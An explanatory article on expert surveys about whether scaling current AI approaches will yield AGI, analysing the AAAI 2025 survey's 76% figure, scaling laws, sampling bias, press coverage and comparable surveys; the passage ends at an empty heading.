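# Expert opinion on whether scaling current approaches will produce general AI

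## What are experts being asked when they are asked whether scaling is enough?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The closest systems today are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power ("compute"), more data and larger models without a new kind of method. Researchers disagree about whether scaling will be enough to reach AGI, and several organisations have surveyed them. The best-known result comes from a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce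 AGI.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the respondents read the question. Researchers use "scaling", "current approaches" and "AGI" each in more than one sense, and the same person can give opposite answers depending on which sense the wording suggests.

### Scaling laws

The case for scaling starts from a measurement. During training, a language model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its prediction error, or "loss", is low when it gave a high probability to the token that really came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. Loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. For a model with N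 parameters and plenty of data, the curve was

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling takes off roughly 5%. Data and compute followed curves of the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The shape of the network, such as how deep or wide it was, made very little difference.

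These regularities are the "scaling laws". They gave developers a way to predict the loss of a large model before paying for it. They also describe steeply diminishing returns: with an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. And the curve has to flatten somewhere, as Kaplan and colleagues pointed out, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. The form in common use today has a floor built in. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write it as

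L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

where p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of data, and ε is the loss that would remain however far a developer scaled. The other symbols are fitted constants. Researchers have revised some of the practical advice too. The 2020 work recommended growing models much faster than datasets, and later work found that the two should grow at the same rate.

### Lower loss is not the same as general ability

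A scaling law predicts loss, but users care about whether a model can draft a contract or find a bug, and these abilities are less closely tied to loss than the smooth curves suggest. Kaplan and colleagues left the relationship open in their discussion. They compared it to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which technologies are behind it.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how performance changed as loss fell. It improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the rest, it jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. The three researchers used data from existing studies and acknowledge that better techniques may make the relationship more regular. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), however, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models trained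 on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even where those capabilities are hard to predict. Loss therefore seems to reflect something real about what a model can do, but the 2026 paper still treats predicting the effect of a further drop in loss as a challenge.

Getting from falling loss to AGI therefore takes a further premise. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, has built a forecasting model on the premise that if an AI system can reproduce a kind of text almost flawlessly, it can do the work of producing that text (Henshall, 2024, *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*). On this view, a system that could reproduce scientific papers flawlessly could do the work of scientists. A researcher can accept every published scaling law and still reject this premise. A survey on whether scaling is enough mostly collects opinions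 about premises like this one, since the curves themselves are not much in dispute.

### Training compute and answering compute

For several years, "scaling" mostly meant increasing the compute used to train a model. But a model also uses compute every time it answers, and developers can increase that amount separately. For example, they can have the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps, or search through several solutions and revise its work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this inference-time scaling and reports that models using it can solve problems that larger base models cannot.

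Reasoning models are the main product of this idea. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Developers make these models by training an ordinary LLM further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers to problems or, in some systems, good individual steps. The model learns to work through a problem at length before it replies. By February 2026, many developers had adopted inference-time scaling, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

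Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether reasoning models are an example of scaling. These models use more compute, which suggests that they are, but they also depend on a training stage that someone had to devise. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training stages can shift performance substantially with no extra compute in the main text-prediction phase. The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous, because surveys rarely define it and its meaning depends on the survey's date. A respondent in early 2024 was unlikely to have reasoning models in mind, while a respondent in 2025 probably did.

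### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue about whether scaling is enough may be arguing about any of these:

- (a) More compute and data alone will suffice. Developers keep today's methods as they are and make everything bigger.
- (b) Today's methods plus incremental improvements will suffice. The improvements are the sort that laboratories make all the time, such as cleaner data or more efficient training.
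- (c) Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies every LLM, will suffice, but only with at least one major new idea. An example would be a way for a model to go on learning from experience after its training ends.
- (d) AGI needs a different kind of method, in which deep learning is at most one component.

A hypothetical language-model researcher thinks that simply enlarging today's systems would stall well short of AGI, but that ten more years of the ordinary engineering she does every week would get there. She rejects (a) and accepts (b). The table shows three questions, with invented wording, that a survey team might plausibly ask her.

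| Question | Her answer | Her place in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Will more compute and data, applied to today's methods, produce AGI? | Unlikely | Doubter |
| Will today's methods, with continued incremental improvement, produce AGI? | Likely | Believer |
| Does AGI require a fundamentally new approach? | No | Believer |

The effect on a whole survey can be large. Suppose that of 100 researchers, 10 think (a) is the minimum AGI will require, 40 think it is (b), 30 (c) and 20 (d). Then 90% doubt that compute and data alone are enough, 50% think incremental improvements to today's methods will be enough, and 80% expect some form of deep learning to produce AGI. A journalist could accurately report any one of these figures, and each would give readers a quite different impression of expert opinion.

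Published descriptions of the debate shift between the claims in this way. Henshall defines the "scaling hypothesis", which he attributes to many people at the leading AI companies, as the idea that more compute and data will lead to AGI even if a few incremental advances are necessary along the way, which is (b). In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask whether scaling existing architectures with more compute and data will be enough or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. The imagined researcher's view matches neither option. Yet they describe even the most optimistic group, the "scaling maximalists", as allowing for incremental algorithmic improvements. No group in their typology holds (a), so someone could reject (a) in a survey and still be a scaling maximalist.

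The boundary between (b) and (c) is also a matter of taste. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, for example, could count as either an incremental improvement or a major new idea. AI systems that help with research complicate the question further. According to Sarma and colleagues, some sceptics hold that current methods can neither reach AGI nor invent the method that would. A researcher who accepts only the first part might think a major idea is missing but expect scaled-up AI to find it. It isn't obvious how she should answer when asked whether scaling is enough.

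### Whether and when

In surveys, experts may be asked whether current approaches are enough for AGI (a sufficiency question) or when AGI, or something like it, will arrive (a timing question). Katja Grace, who led a large survey of AI researchers for the research project AI Impacts, distinguishes between the two, according to Henshall. She first asks whether current methods, with more compute and data and a few tweaks, will be sufficient. Even if they are, she says, it is unclear how far away AGI is, and something such as a shortage of training data could get in the way.

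Whether scaling is enough and when general AI will arrive are separate questions. A researcher may believe that (b) is true but that the necessary compute is forty years off. Another may be sure that a major idea is missing but expect someone to publish it by 2030. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is close to the second case. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* includes his remark that nobody will get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs. Yet in October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. An early forecast is therefore weak evidence that an expert trusts scaling, and doubt about scaling is weak evidence that an expert expects a late date.

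### What counts as AGI

The answers to both kinds of question depend on how strictly the survey team defines general AI. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a loose definition: a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". AI Impacts uses a strict definition, asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. But an older definition of HLMI, cited by Sarma and colleagues, requires only that machines carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

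Experts' timelines can differ greatly depending on which milestone they are asked about. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2047. For "full automation of labor", a separate question in the same survey, the median date was 2116, 69 years later.

A stricter definition of AGI can also change whether an expert thinks scaling is enough, because it may include an ability that scaling does not obviously supply. A researcher who thinks a system that handles most office work might need only (b) may well move to (c) if AGI must also do every physical job, on the grounds that robots need a new idea. Another definition, based on psychologists' models of human cognition, breaks intelligence into ten areas and scores AI systems on them. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57%, with critical deficits in areas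 such as long-term memory. Anyone who thinks that long-term memory requires a new mechanism will say that current approaches fall short of AGI under this definition, however much scores in the other areas improve.

### The "capability crux"

Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. They call whether scaling will suffice the "capability crux" (a crux is a question whose answer would change a person's forecast) and consider it arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They lay out the arguments but do not count how many experts hold each view. LLMs drafted most of their report, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.

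Experts who think current approaches will suffice note that scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason to expect the laws to fail at any particular size. Systems built this way now do competent work in programming, mathematics and medicine, which these experts take as evidence that the systems have learned more than narrow tricks. If human-written text runs short, developers can generate synthetic data, train more efficiently, give models tools and let them reason for longer. On this view, reaching general AI requires only enough scale and incremental improvements to current methods.

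Those who doubt that scaling is enough think current systems lack something that size will not supply. Candidates include an internal model of how the world works, a grasp of cause and effect, and the ability to learn from little experience. Transformer points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. Doubters also cite failures on problems unlike those in the training data, and one estimate that developers will exhaust the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. They disagree widely about the remedy. Some expect a few targeted innovations within deep learning (c), and others expect a more radical break (d).

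Both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so rising scores alone will not show which is right. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle tasks that are new to them. Nobody yet has a reliable way to distinguish that kind of generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples.

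## What did the 2025 AAAI survey find, and who answered it?

The 76% figure comes from a questionnaire that accompanied a much larger study. In summer 2024 Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher and then AAAI's president, brought together 24 experienced AI researchers to describe where the field was heading. They wrote a report with chapters on 17 topics, from reasoning and robotics to geopolitics. AAAI (2025) published it in March, and Rossi announced it at the society's annual conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

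Most of the panel worked at universities. Only three of the 24 listed a company (Microsoft or one of Sony's research arms) among their affiliations. Outside contributors helped with particular chapters. Those for the AGI chapter were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Peter Norvig of Google; and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research. Nobody on either list gave OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

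Rossi also wanted to hear from the society's wider community, so AAAI's staff prepared a survey on the same topics, which drew 475 respondents. Of these, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% worked in corporate research, an imbalance that matters if the two groups disagree about scaling. About 20% were students. By region, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. The vast majority named AI as one of their main fields, and some also listed others, such as neuroscience or philosophy.

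AAAI does not appear to have published the survey's dates or the number of people it invited. Without the number invited, nobody can calculate the response rate, and 475 replies to 1,000 invitations would be much better evidence than 475 replies to 20,000. The survey must have run between the start of the project and March 2025. OpenAI released o1 during that period, so some people may have answered before they had used a reasoning model.

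### The scaling question

According to the AGI chapter, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The chapter quotes only those phrases from the question, and its summary of the answers does not define AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that, according to the study, the field has no formal definition of AGI or agreed test for it. Respondents probably used their own definitions.

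The question's wording is closest to claim (a) in the previous section, that more compute and data alone will suffice. But "current AI approaches" could also cover (b), since laboratories already make incremental improvements. The panel read the answers more broadly, writing in its summary that they suggest doubts about "whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient", which is closer to rejecting (b), and perhaps (c) as well. The answers can't support so broad a reading, because the imagined language-model researcher, who expects ten more years of ordinary engineering to produce AGI, could have ticked "unlikely" without doubting the paradigm.

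The summary also combines the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely" into one figure. A respondent who gave scaling a 35% chance of success and one who gave it 1% could both be among the 76%, though they would have very different expectations about the next decade. The summary doesn't break down the other 24%, who may all have thought success likely or may include some who picked a neutral option.

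AAAI also asked whether neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence. The vast majority of respondents said no, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) puts the figure at 84%.

The share of respondents who doubted scaling was eight percentage points lower than the share who doubted that neural networks alone could reach AGI. This is odd, because anyone who thinks neural networks alone cannot reach AGI should also think that bigger versions of today's neural networks won't. Some respondents may have counted hybrid systems as "current AI approaches". Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, solves Olympiad geometry problems by combining a neural network with older rule-based methods. A researcher could expect scaled-up hybrids to succeed and still think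 neural networks insufficient by themselves. Alternatively, different people may have answered the two questions, or only the scaling question may have offered a neutral answer. Whatever the explanation, the gap is a reason not to treat either percentage as a precise measure of belief.

The chapter's other results are about what the field should do. Asked to choose between designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing AGI directly, 77% of respondents prioritized the first and 23% the second. Those figures add up to 100%, so there was probably no middle option. According to The Decoder, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, and 82% thought that AGI systems developed by private companies should be under public control.

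These answers are weak evidence of what respondents thought about scaling. Someone who was certain that scaling would produce AGI within five years might be especially keen to put risks and benefits first, but so might someone who thought AGI was a distraction. The answers do suggest that respondents took AGI seriously as a possibility, since people who thought it could never exist would have little reason to care who controlled it.

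### How many people are behind the 76%?

News reports usually give the 76% alongside the survey's total of 475 respondents, but fewer people may have answered that question because AAAI let respondents choose their topics. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot). AAAI does not appear to have published the number who answered the AGI questions.

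For two other chapters, readers can work out how many people answered because the panel gave percentages to two decimal places. In the chapter on ethics and safety, 58.75% of respondents named privacy as a pressing challenge, 49.38% named responsibility, and 71.88% favoured technical research to make AI safer. Those percentages correspond to 94, 79 and 115 people out of 160. The same method gives about 167 respondents for the chapter on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Each group is about a third of the survey's 475 respondents. The method doesn't work for the AGI results because they are in whole percentages, which are consistent with many different group sizes.

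The number matters for the random error, which is the amount by which a sample's answer is likely to differ from the whole population's through luck alone. For a proportion p in a random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 0.76, and n is 475 if all respondents answered. The square root is 0.0196, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.038, or about 4 percentage points either way. The table shows the same calculation for the two shares AAAI published for other topics.

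| Share who answered the AGI questions | Number of people | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 475 | ±4 points | 72% to 80% |
| 55% | about 262 | ±5 points | 71% to 81% |
| 31% | about 147 | ±7 points | 69% to 83% |

Even in the last row, doubters are a clear majority. If random error were the only problem, the unpublished number would hardly matter.

But the formula applies only to random samples, and these respondents chose whether to take the survey and which topics to answer. If people who doubt scaling were more willing to take the survey or to answer on this topic, the result would be too high, and the margin of error would not include that error. Suppose AAAI's community is split evenly on scaling, but doubters are just over three times as likely to answer. The survey would then find 76% doubters. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the margin of error to about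 1 point, but the result would still be 26 points too high.

In the embodied AI chapter, the panel warns that respondents to that topic were self-selected and that readers should keep the bias in mind. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their own research. For embodied AI, 74% called it at least somewhat relevant. People mostly answered questions about topics they worked on, so the AGI questions probably attracted those with a particular interest in AGI.

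It isn't clear which way that would push the answer. People who find AGI exciting have a reason to choose the topic, and so do people who are tired of hearing about it. If 31% of the 475 respondents answered the question, about 112 people expressed doubt. The share of doubters among all 475 would then be between 24%, if nobody who skipped the question shared that doubt, and 93%, if everybody did. If 55% answered, the limits are 42% and 87%. These extremes are very unlikely. A milder assumption is that those who skipped the question were evenly split, which would put the overall share at 58% if 31% answered and 64% if 55% did.

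So a majority of the 475 respondents probably doubted that scaling would be enough, but the true share could easily differ from 76% by ten points or more. How well the respondents represent the wider AAAI community is harder to judge, because the number of people who ignored the survey is unknown.

### What respondents thought was missing

The most specific evidence comes from the reasoning chapter. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI is an older family of methods in which programmers write facts and rules in a formal language and the computer draws logical conclusions from them. Of those who answered, 61.8% said 50% or more, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

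These numbers are hard to interpret. There is no agreed way to measure how symbolic a system is, so one respondent might have thought of the share of computing time and another of the number of components. The published figures also imply that 37% of respondents chose a value of at least 50% but below 75%, and people often choose the middle of a scale when they are unsure. In addition, the question was about reasoning, which is only part of AGI.

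Other answers in the same chapter suggest that respondents were less attached to symbolic methods. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use "a formal system and solver" to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results. Both properties are typical of symbolic AI. The chapter describes the second figure as surprising and proposes that the field do more to explain why formal techniques matter. Support was much stronger for combining symbolic and neural methods, with 76.9% rating the integration of learning and reasoning as very important. This suggests that most respondents wanted to add to neural networks rather than replace them.

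The chapter on factuality and trustworthiness supports the same conclusion. Of the six approaches AAAI listed for making AI systems more factual, research on new neural network architectures had the most support, with 73% calling it important or very important. New architectures also had the most support for improving trustworthiness, at 77%, compared with 61% for replacing neural networks with models that people can understand. A new architecture could be a major idea within deep learning, which is claim (c). The symbolic AI result alone would make respondents look more like supporters of (d), a different kind of method.

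The panel gave its own list of what current systems lack. According to The Decoder, the AGI chapter names these gaps:

- long-term planning, or choosing a sequence of actions that leads to a distant goal
- continual learning after training ends
- a structured memory for particular past events, like the one people have
- causal reasoning, or working out what would happen if something were different
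- interaction with the real world

The panel made this list after the first reasoning models had appeared, and it acknowledged recent progress from letting models compute for longer. But the weaknesses of early 2025 systems are evidence against scaling only if there is reason to think that larger versions would share them.

The embodied AI chapter gives such a reason for the last gap. Text leaves out much of common sense because writers assume readers already have it, and an agent that only watches video never learns how to act. On this argument, more text and video would not help, though practice in the world or in a simulation might. Even so, the panel was less settled than the headline result might suggest. The same chapter sees no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level ability, and suggests that researchers may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks. The reasoning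 chapter leaves open whether AGI needs breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and symbolic methods.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a member of the panel, has the most general objection. He told Live Science that current approaches "all involve training large feedforward circuits" (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*). A feedforward circuit passes information in one direction, from input to output, through a fixed number of steps.

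The board game Go shows why that might matter. Stones of the same colour that touch each other form a group, which is captured or survives as a whole. A short computer program with a loop can trace a group of any size by moving from each stone to its neighbours until none are left. A circuit without loops must have every step built in, and a large enough group will need more steps than the circuit has. Russell thinks circuits must be enormous to represent concepts of this kind even approximately, "essentially as a glorified lookup table". This would explain why they need so much data and why their knowledge has gaps. As evidence, he points out that ordinary human players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

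Reasoning models weaken the objection somewhat. When a model writes out intermediate steps, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so the system has a kind of loop. But the network that produces each token is still a feedforward circuit, and gaps in what it has learned can still cause errors in the chain of steps. Russell discussed the AGI chapter again with Rossi and two other panel members in AIhub's video discussion *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). There is no published count of how many respondents share his reasoning.

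Rossi explains this differently. In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM's website, she told Brodsky that some models solve Olympiad problems but fail at arithmetic a schoolchild could do. She takes this as a sign that they recognise statistical patterns without understanding concepts. She suggests a hybrid, in which a language model might propose an answer and a symbolic component might check whether it makes logical sense. IBM, her employer, is investing in this kind of system.

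Hybrids have some experimental support. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, built a system that uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they are arranged. She told *Nature* that a pure neural network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on the task. Her system needed a tenth as many, and with 1% as many it still reached 92%. The task is narrow, however, and suits symbolic methods well.

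Others think most respondents favor the wrong remedy. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued since 2019 that methods that learn and search with large amounts of computation repeatedly outperform methods built on human knowledge. He told *Nature* that adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "is probably a mistake". LeCun, who doesn't believe scaling LLMs will be enough, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. As his case shows, the 76% who gave the same answer about scaling may still reject one another's alternatives to it.

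### What the press made of it

Some reports stayed close to the survey's wording. Futurism kept the phrase "scaling up" and the two answer categories. Fortune (2025) also kept the wording, but cited the result as evidence that most academics in the field appeared to back LeCun. The survey can't show that, because its respondents were self-selected and a third of them did not give academia as their main affiliation.

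The most common change was to make the question about LLMs. Live Science reported that 76% doubted that scaling up "large language models" would work, and The Decoder's headline was also about language models. The question was about current AI approaches in general, which also include image and video models, game-playing systems and robots that learn by trial and error. The LLM version follows from this broader finding, because somebody who doubts that scaling up all current approaches will work should also doubt that scaling up one of them will. The reverse does not hold, because a researcher could give up on LLMs and still expect scaling up robot learning to work. In practice, many respondents may have had LLMs in mind anyway, since most of the public argument was about them.

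TechSpot described the question as being about adding more computing power and data to current models. This description states claim (a) more clearly than anything in the AAAI summary. Most respondents may well have understood the question this way, but the description is TechSpot's interpretation.

Press coverage also misdescribed who had answered the survey and what they had rejected. Live Science called the respondents "industry experts", although only 19% worked in corporate research. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* referred to a panel of hundreds of researchers, mixing up the 24 panel members with the 475 survey respondents. The panel discussed the subject for months and gave arguments in its chapters, whereas the survey recorded quick individual answers. The headline of Ticong (2025), *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reported that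 76% of researchers called AGI an "unrealistic goal". Only the article's text limits this to existing technology. Respondents were judging one route to AGI, and somebody who rejects that route may still expect another to succeed soon.

Live Science also reported that some respondents pointed to flat benchmark scores and to the fact that OpenAI had not yet released its rumoured GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025, so arguments of this sort were out of date within months. Russell's objection to circuits does not depend on when companies release their models.

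Several reports described a change in opinion, and TechSpot and Brodsky both wrote of "growing skepticism" about scaling. Measuring a change requires asking the same question at least twice, preferably of the same people or of groups chosen in the same way. AAAI does not appear to have asked its community this question before. An earlier AAAI presidential panel, on long-term AI futures, considered the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, but the abstract of its interim report mentions no survey of members. A single survey can't show whether doubts about scaling were growing in early 2025 or shrinking as reasoning models improved.

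## What have other surveys found when they asked about sufficiency?

At least three other surveys have asked researchers something close to AAAI's scaling question. In each, a majority doubted that the methods of the time would be enough. Those majorities ranged from 52% to 83%, probably in large part because no two teams asked about quite the same thing.

### The 2022 survey of language researchers

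The oldest of the three surveys comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey in May and June 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). The survey is too old to be a guide to current opinion, but they designed it carefully and published far more detail than AAAI did.

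Respondents marked each of 32 statements "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". One statement claimed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques", with compute and data "that could come to exist this century", would be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% agreed or weakly agreed.

The team set out to survey active researchers, defined as people with at least two recent papers at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scientific society. Of the 6,323 people they counted, 327 responded, or about 5%. The team advertised through the ACL's mailing list, Twitter, Slack channels and WeChat, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, and wrote personally to prolific authors. They promised to give $10 to charity for each person who took part. The largest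 group of respondents, 37%, came through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while researchers in China made up 3% of respondents and 9% of members.

The random error on the 17% is about 4 points either way. The larger worry is that the 5% who answered differed from the 95% who didn't. But if the field was evenly split on scaling, people who rejected the statement were nearly five times as likely to take part as people who accepted it. That seems unlikely, because the questionnaire also covered peer review, ethics and carbon footprints, and few people can have joined mainly to give their opinion on scaling. AAAI's respondents, by contrast, could choose their topics.

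The statement is a fairly clean test of claim (a), that more compute and data alone will suffice, because "established existing techniques" leaves little room for improvements to the methods. However, it covers only language rather than AGI, which makes it easier to satisfy. It also covers *any* important problem, so a respondent who could think of one exception had a reason to disagree. For example, a respondent might have doubted that scaling would solve translation for a language with a few hundred speakers, where enough text may never exist, but still expected it to solve nearly everything else.

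Michael and colleagues separately asked respondents whether they agreed that recent developments in large-scale modelling, such as language models and reinforcement learning, "are significant steps toward the development of AGI", and 57% did. The team deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the community should use.

If 57% accepted this statement and only 17% accepted the one about scaling, at least 40% must have accepted the first and rejected the second. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between whether scaling will keep delivering gains and whether those gains will ever add up to general intelligence, and a researcher can consistently say yes to the first and no to the second. Large models could be a significant step towards AGI under any of claims (a) to (c), and even under (d) if deep learning turns out to be one of the components,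 so the 57% figure is very weak evidence about sufficiency.

Two other statements bear on (d), the claim that AGI needs a different kind of method. Half of respondents agreed that some important language problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax. And 51% agreed that some would require strong "inductive biases" designed by experts, meaning assumptions built into a system rather than learned from data. Symbolic systems were one of the statement's examples.

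Since 83% rejected the scaling statement and 49% rejected the one about expert-designed biases, at least 32% rejected both. These respondents thought that scaling up existing techniques would not be enough, but they did not expect the solution to be knowledge that experts build in by hand. They could have held (b), that ordinary incremental improvements will be enough, or (c), that deep learning needs a major new idea. The 17% figure alone does not distinguish them from supporters of symbolic AI.

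### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The survey was a "metasurvey" because respondents also had to predict one another's answers. After each group of statements, they estimated what share of respondents would agree with each one, choosing from five equal bands between 0–20% and 80–100%. Michael and colleagues replaced each band with its midpoint and took the average. The average prediction for the scaling statement was 47%, while 17% of respondents actually agreed with it. This was the largest gap for any statement in the survey.

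Some of the gap could be an artefact of the method. People who have no idea tend to choose the middle band, which pulls the average towards 50%. To see how much this could explain, suppose that a share u of respondents chose the middle band out of ignorance and everyone else correctly chose the lowest band, whose midpoint is 10%. An average of 47% would then require

10(1 − u) + 50u = 47

which gives u = 0.925. More than nine in ten respondents would have had to be guessing. The predictions in fact varied widely, so a good number of people must have expected most of their colleagues to believe in scaling.

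Respondents made similar mistakes about related statements. On average, they predicted that 58% would agree that the field focused too much on scaling up models, but 72% did. They also underestimated support for linguistic structure and expert-designed biases, but predicted the near-even split over progress towards AGI quite well. Confidence was not a good indicator of accuracy, since the 5% who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error of any group.

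Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models did not reflect what NLP researchers as a whole believed. A few prominent enthusiasts can make an opinion seem common, especially on social media, where many of these respondents followed the field. An expert's claim about what "most researchers" think deserves caution if it doesn't cite a survey, because these researchers were badly wrong about their own colleagues' views.

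The gap also makes the 17% harder to interpret. The team warns that answers probably fall somewhere between sincere belief and signalling, in which people show where they stand relative to what they see as the accepted view. A respondent who thought half the field had too much faith in scaling might have rejected the statement partly in protest. AAAI's respondents may have had the same motive, since they answered while companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models.

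### Will "similar technology" become intelligent?

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked a related question between November 2024 and January 2025, shortly after OpenAI released o1. They asked respondents whether they agreed that "future systems based on similar technology" would meet their own criteria for intelligence if current LLM-based systems did not. Of the 291 people who answered, 7% strongly agreed, 33% agreed, 44% disagreed and 16% strongly disagreed. In total, 60% disagreed or strongly disagreed, with a random error of about 6 points either way.

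Højer and colleagues recruited through academic mailing lists, Bluesky, LinkedIn and their own networks. They wanted respondents from several fields that use the word "intelligence", so the 303 people who completed the survey included neuroscientists and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers. Most worked in academia. Another 86 started the survey but didn't finish, many stopping just after the background questions. The team takes this as a sign that even researchers interested in intelligence find it hard to say what they mean by it.

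"Similar technology" is broader than "scaling up". The hypothetical language-model researcher, who rejects (a) but accepts (b), could agree here, and so could someone who expects one major new idea, provided the result was still similar enough to an LLM. Disagreeing therefore means rejecting (b) and possibly (c).

The larger difficulty is that these respondents did not use "intelligence" to mean AGI. The criteria they most often chose as relevant were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, each selected by more than 80%. When asked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, more of them marked ants than current LLM-based systems. Ants lack the breadth of ability that most definitions of AGI require, so many respondents evidently had in mind a flexible way of dealing with the world instead. Someone with that view could expect future LLMs to do most office work and still not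 call them intelligent.

The "if" at the start of the question causes another problem. About 30% of respondents thought that the LLMs of 2024 were already intelligent, so the question did not apply to them, but nearly everyone answered it. If all of this 30% also agreed about future systems, they would make up three-quarters of the 40% who agreed. Among the other 70%, the people the question was meant for, only about one in seven would then have expected similar technology to succeed.

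### Does AGI need a breakthrough?

In the newest survey, Cybernews, an online publication, asked 103 researchers directly about AGI between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, counting preprints (papers posted before peer review). Of the researchers, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The other two presumably gave another answer or none.

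Cybernews also defined AGI for respondents as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. This is an improvement on AAAI's summary, which gives no definition.

The question also usefully separates (a) and (b) from (c) and (d). The incremental improvements that laboratories make every month are not fundamental breakthroughs, so someone who holds (a) or (b) should answer that current methods suffice, and someone who holds (c) or (d) should answer that a breakthrough is needed. The exact English wording could still shift that boundary. Playtech's Romanian article refers to a fundamental discovery, while Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, in French, refers to a technological *rupture*, or break. A new training method might count as a discovery without being much of a break with the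 past.

The survey's main weakness is its sample. Neither article explains how Cybernews found its respondents or how many researchers ignored the invitation. By region, 44% came from Europe, 26% from Asia and 21% from North America. A sample of 103 people would be less than 2% of the authors whom Michael and colleagues counted in 2022 in NLP alone. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error on the 52.4% would be about 10 points, for a range of roughly 43% to 62%. The survey can't establish that most AI researchers think a breakthrough is necessary. It is better evidence that people like its respondents are more likely to think so than to be satisfied with current methods, since 54 gave the first answer and only 20 gave the second.

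#### The people who said AGI already exists

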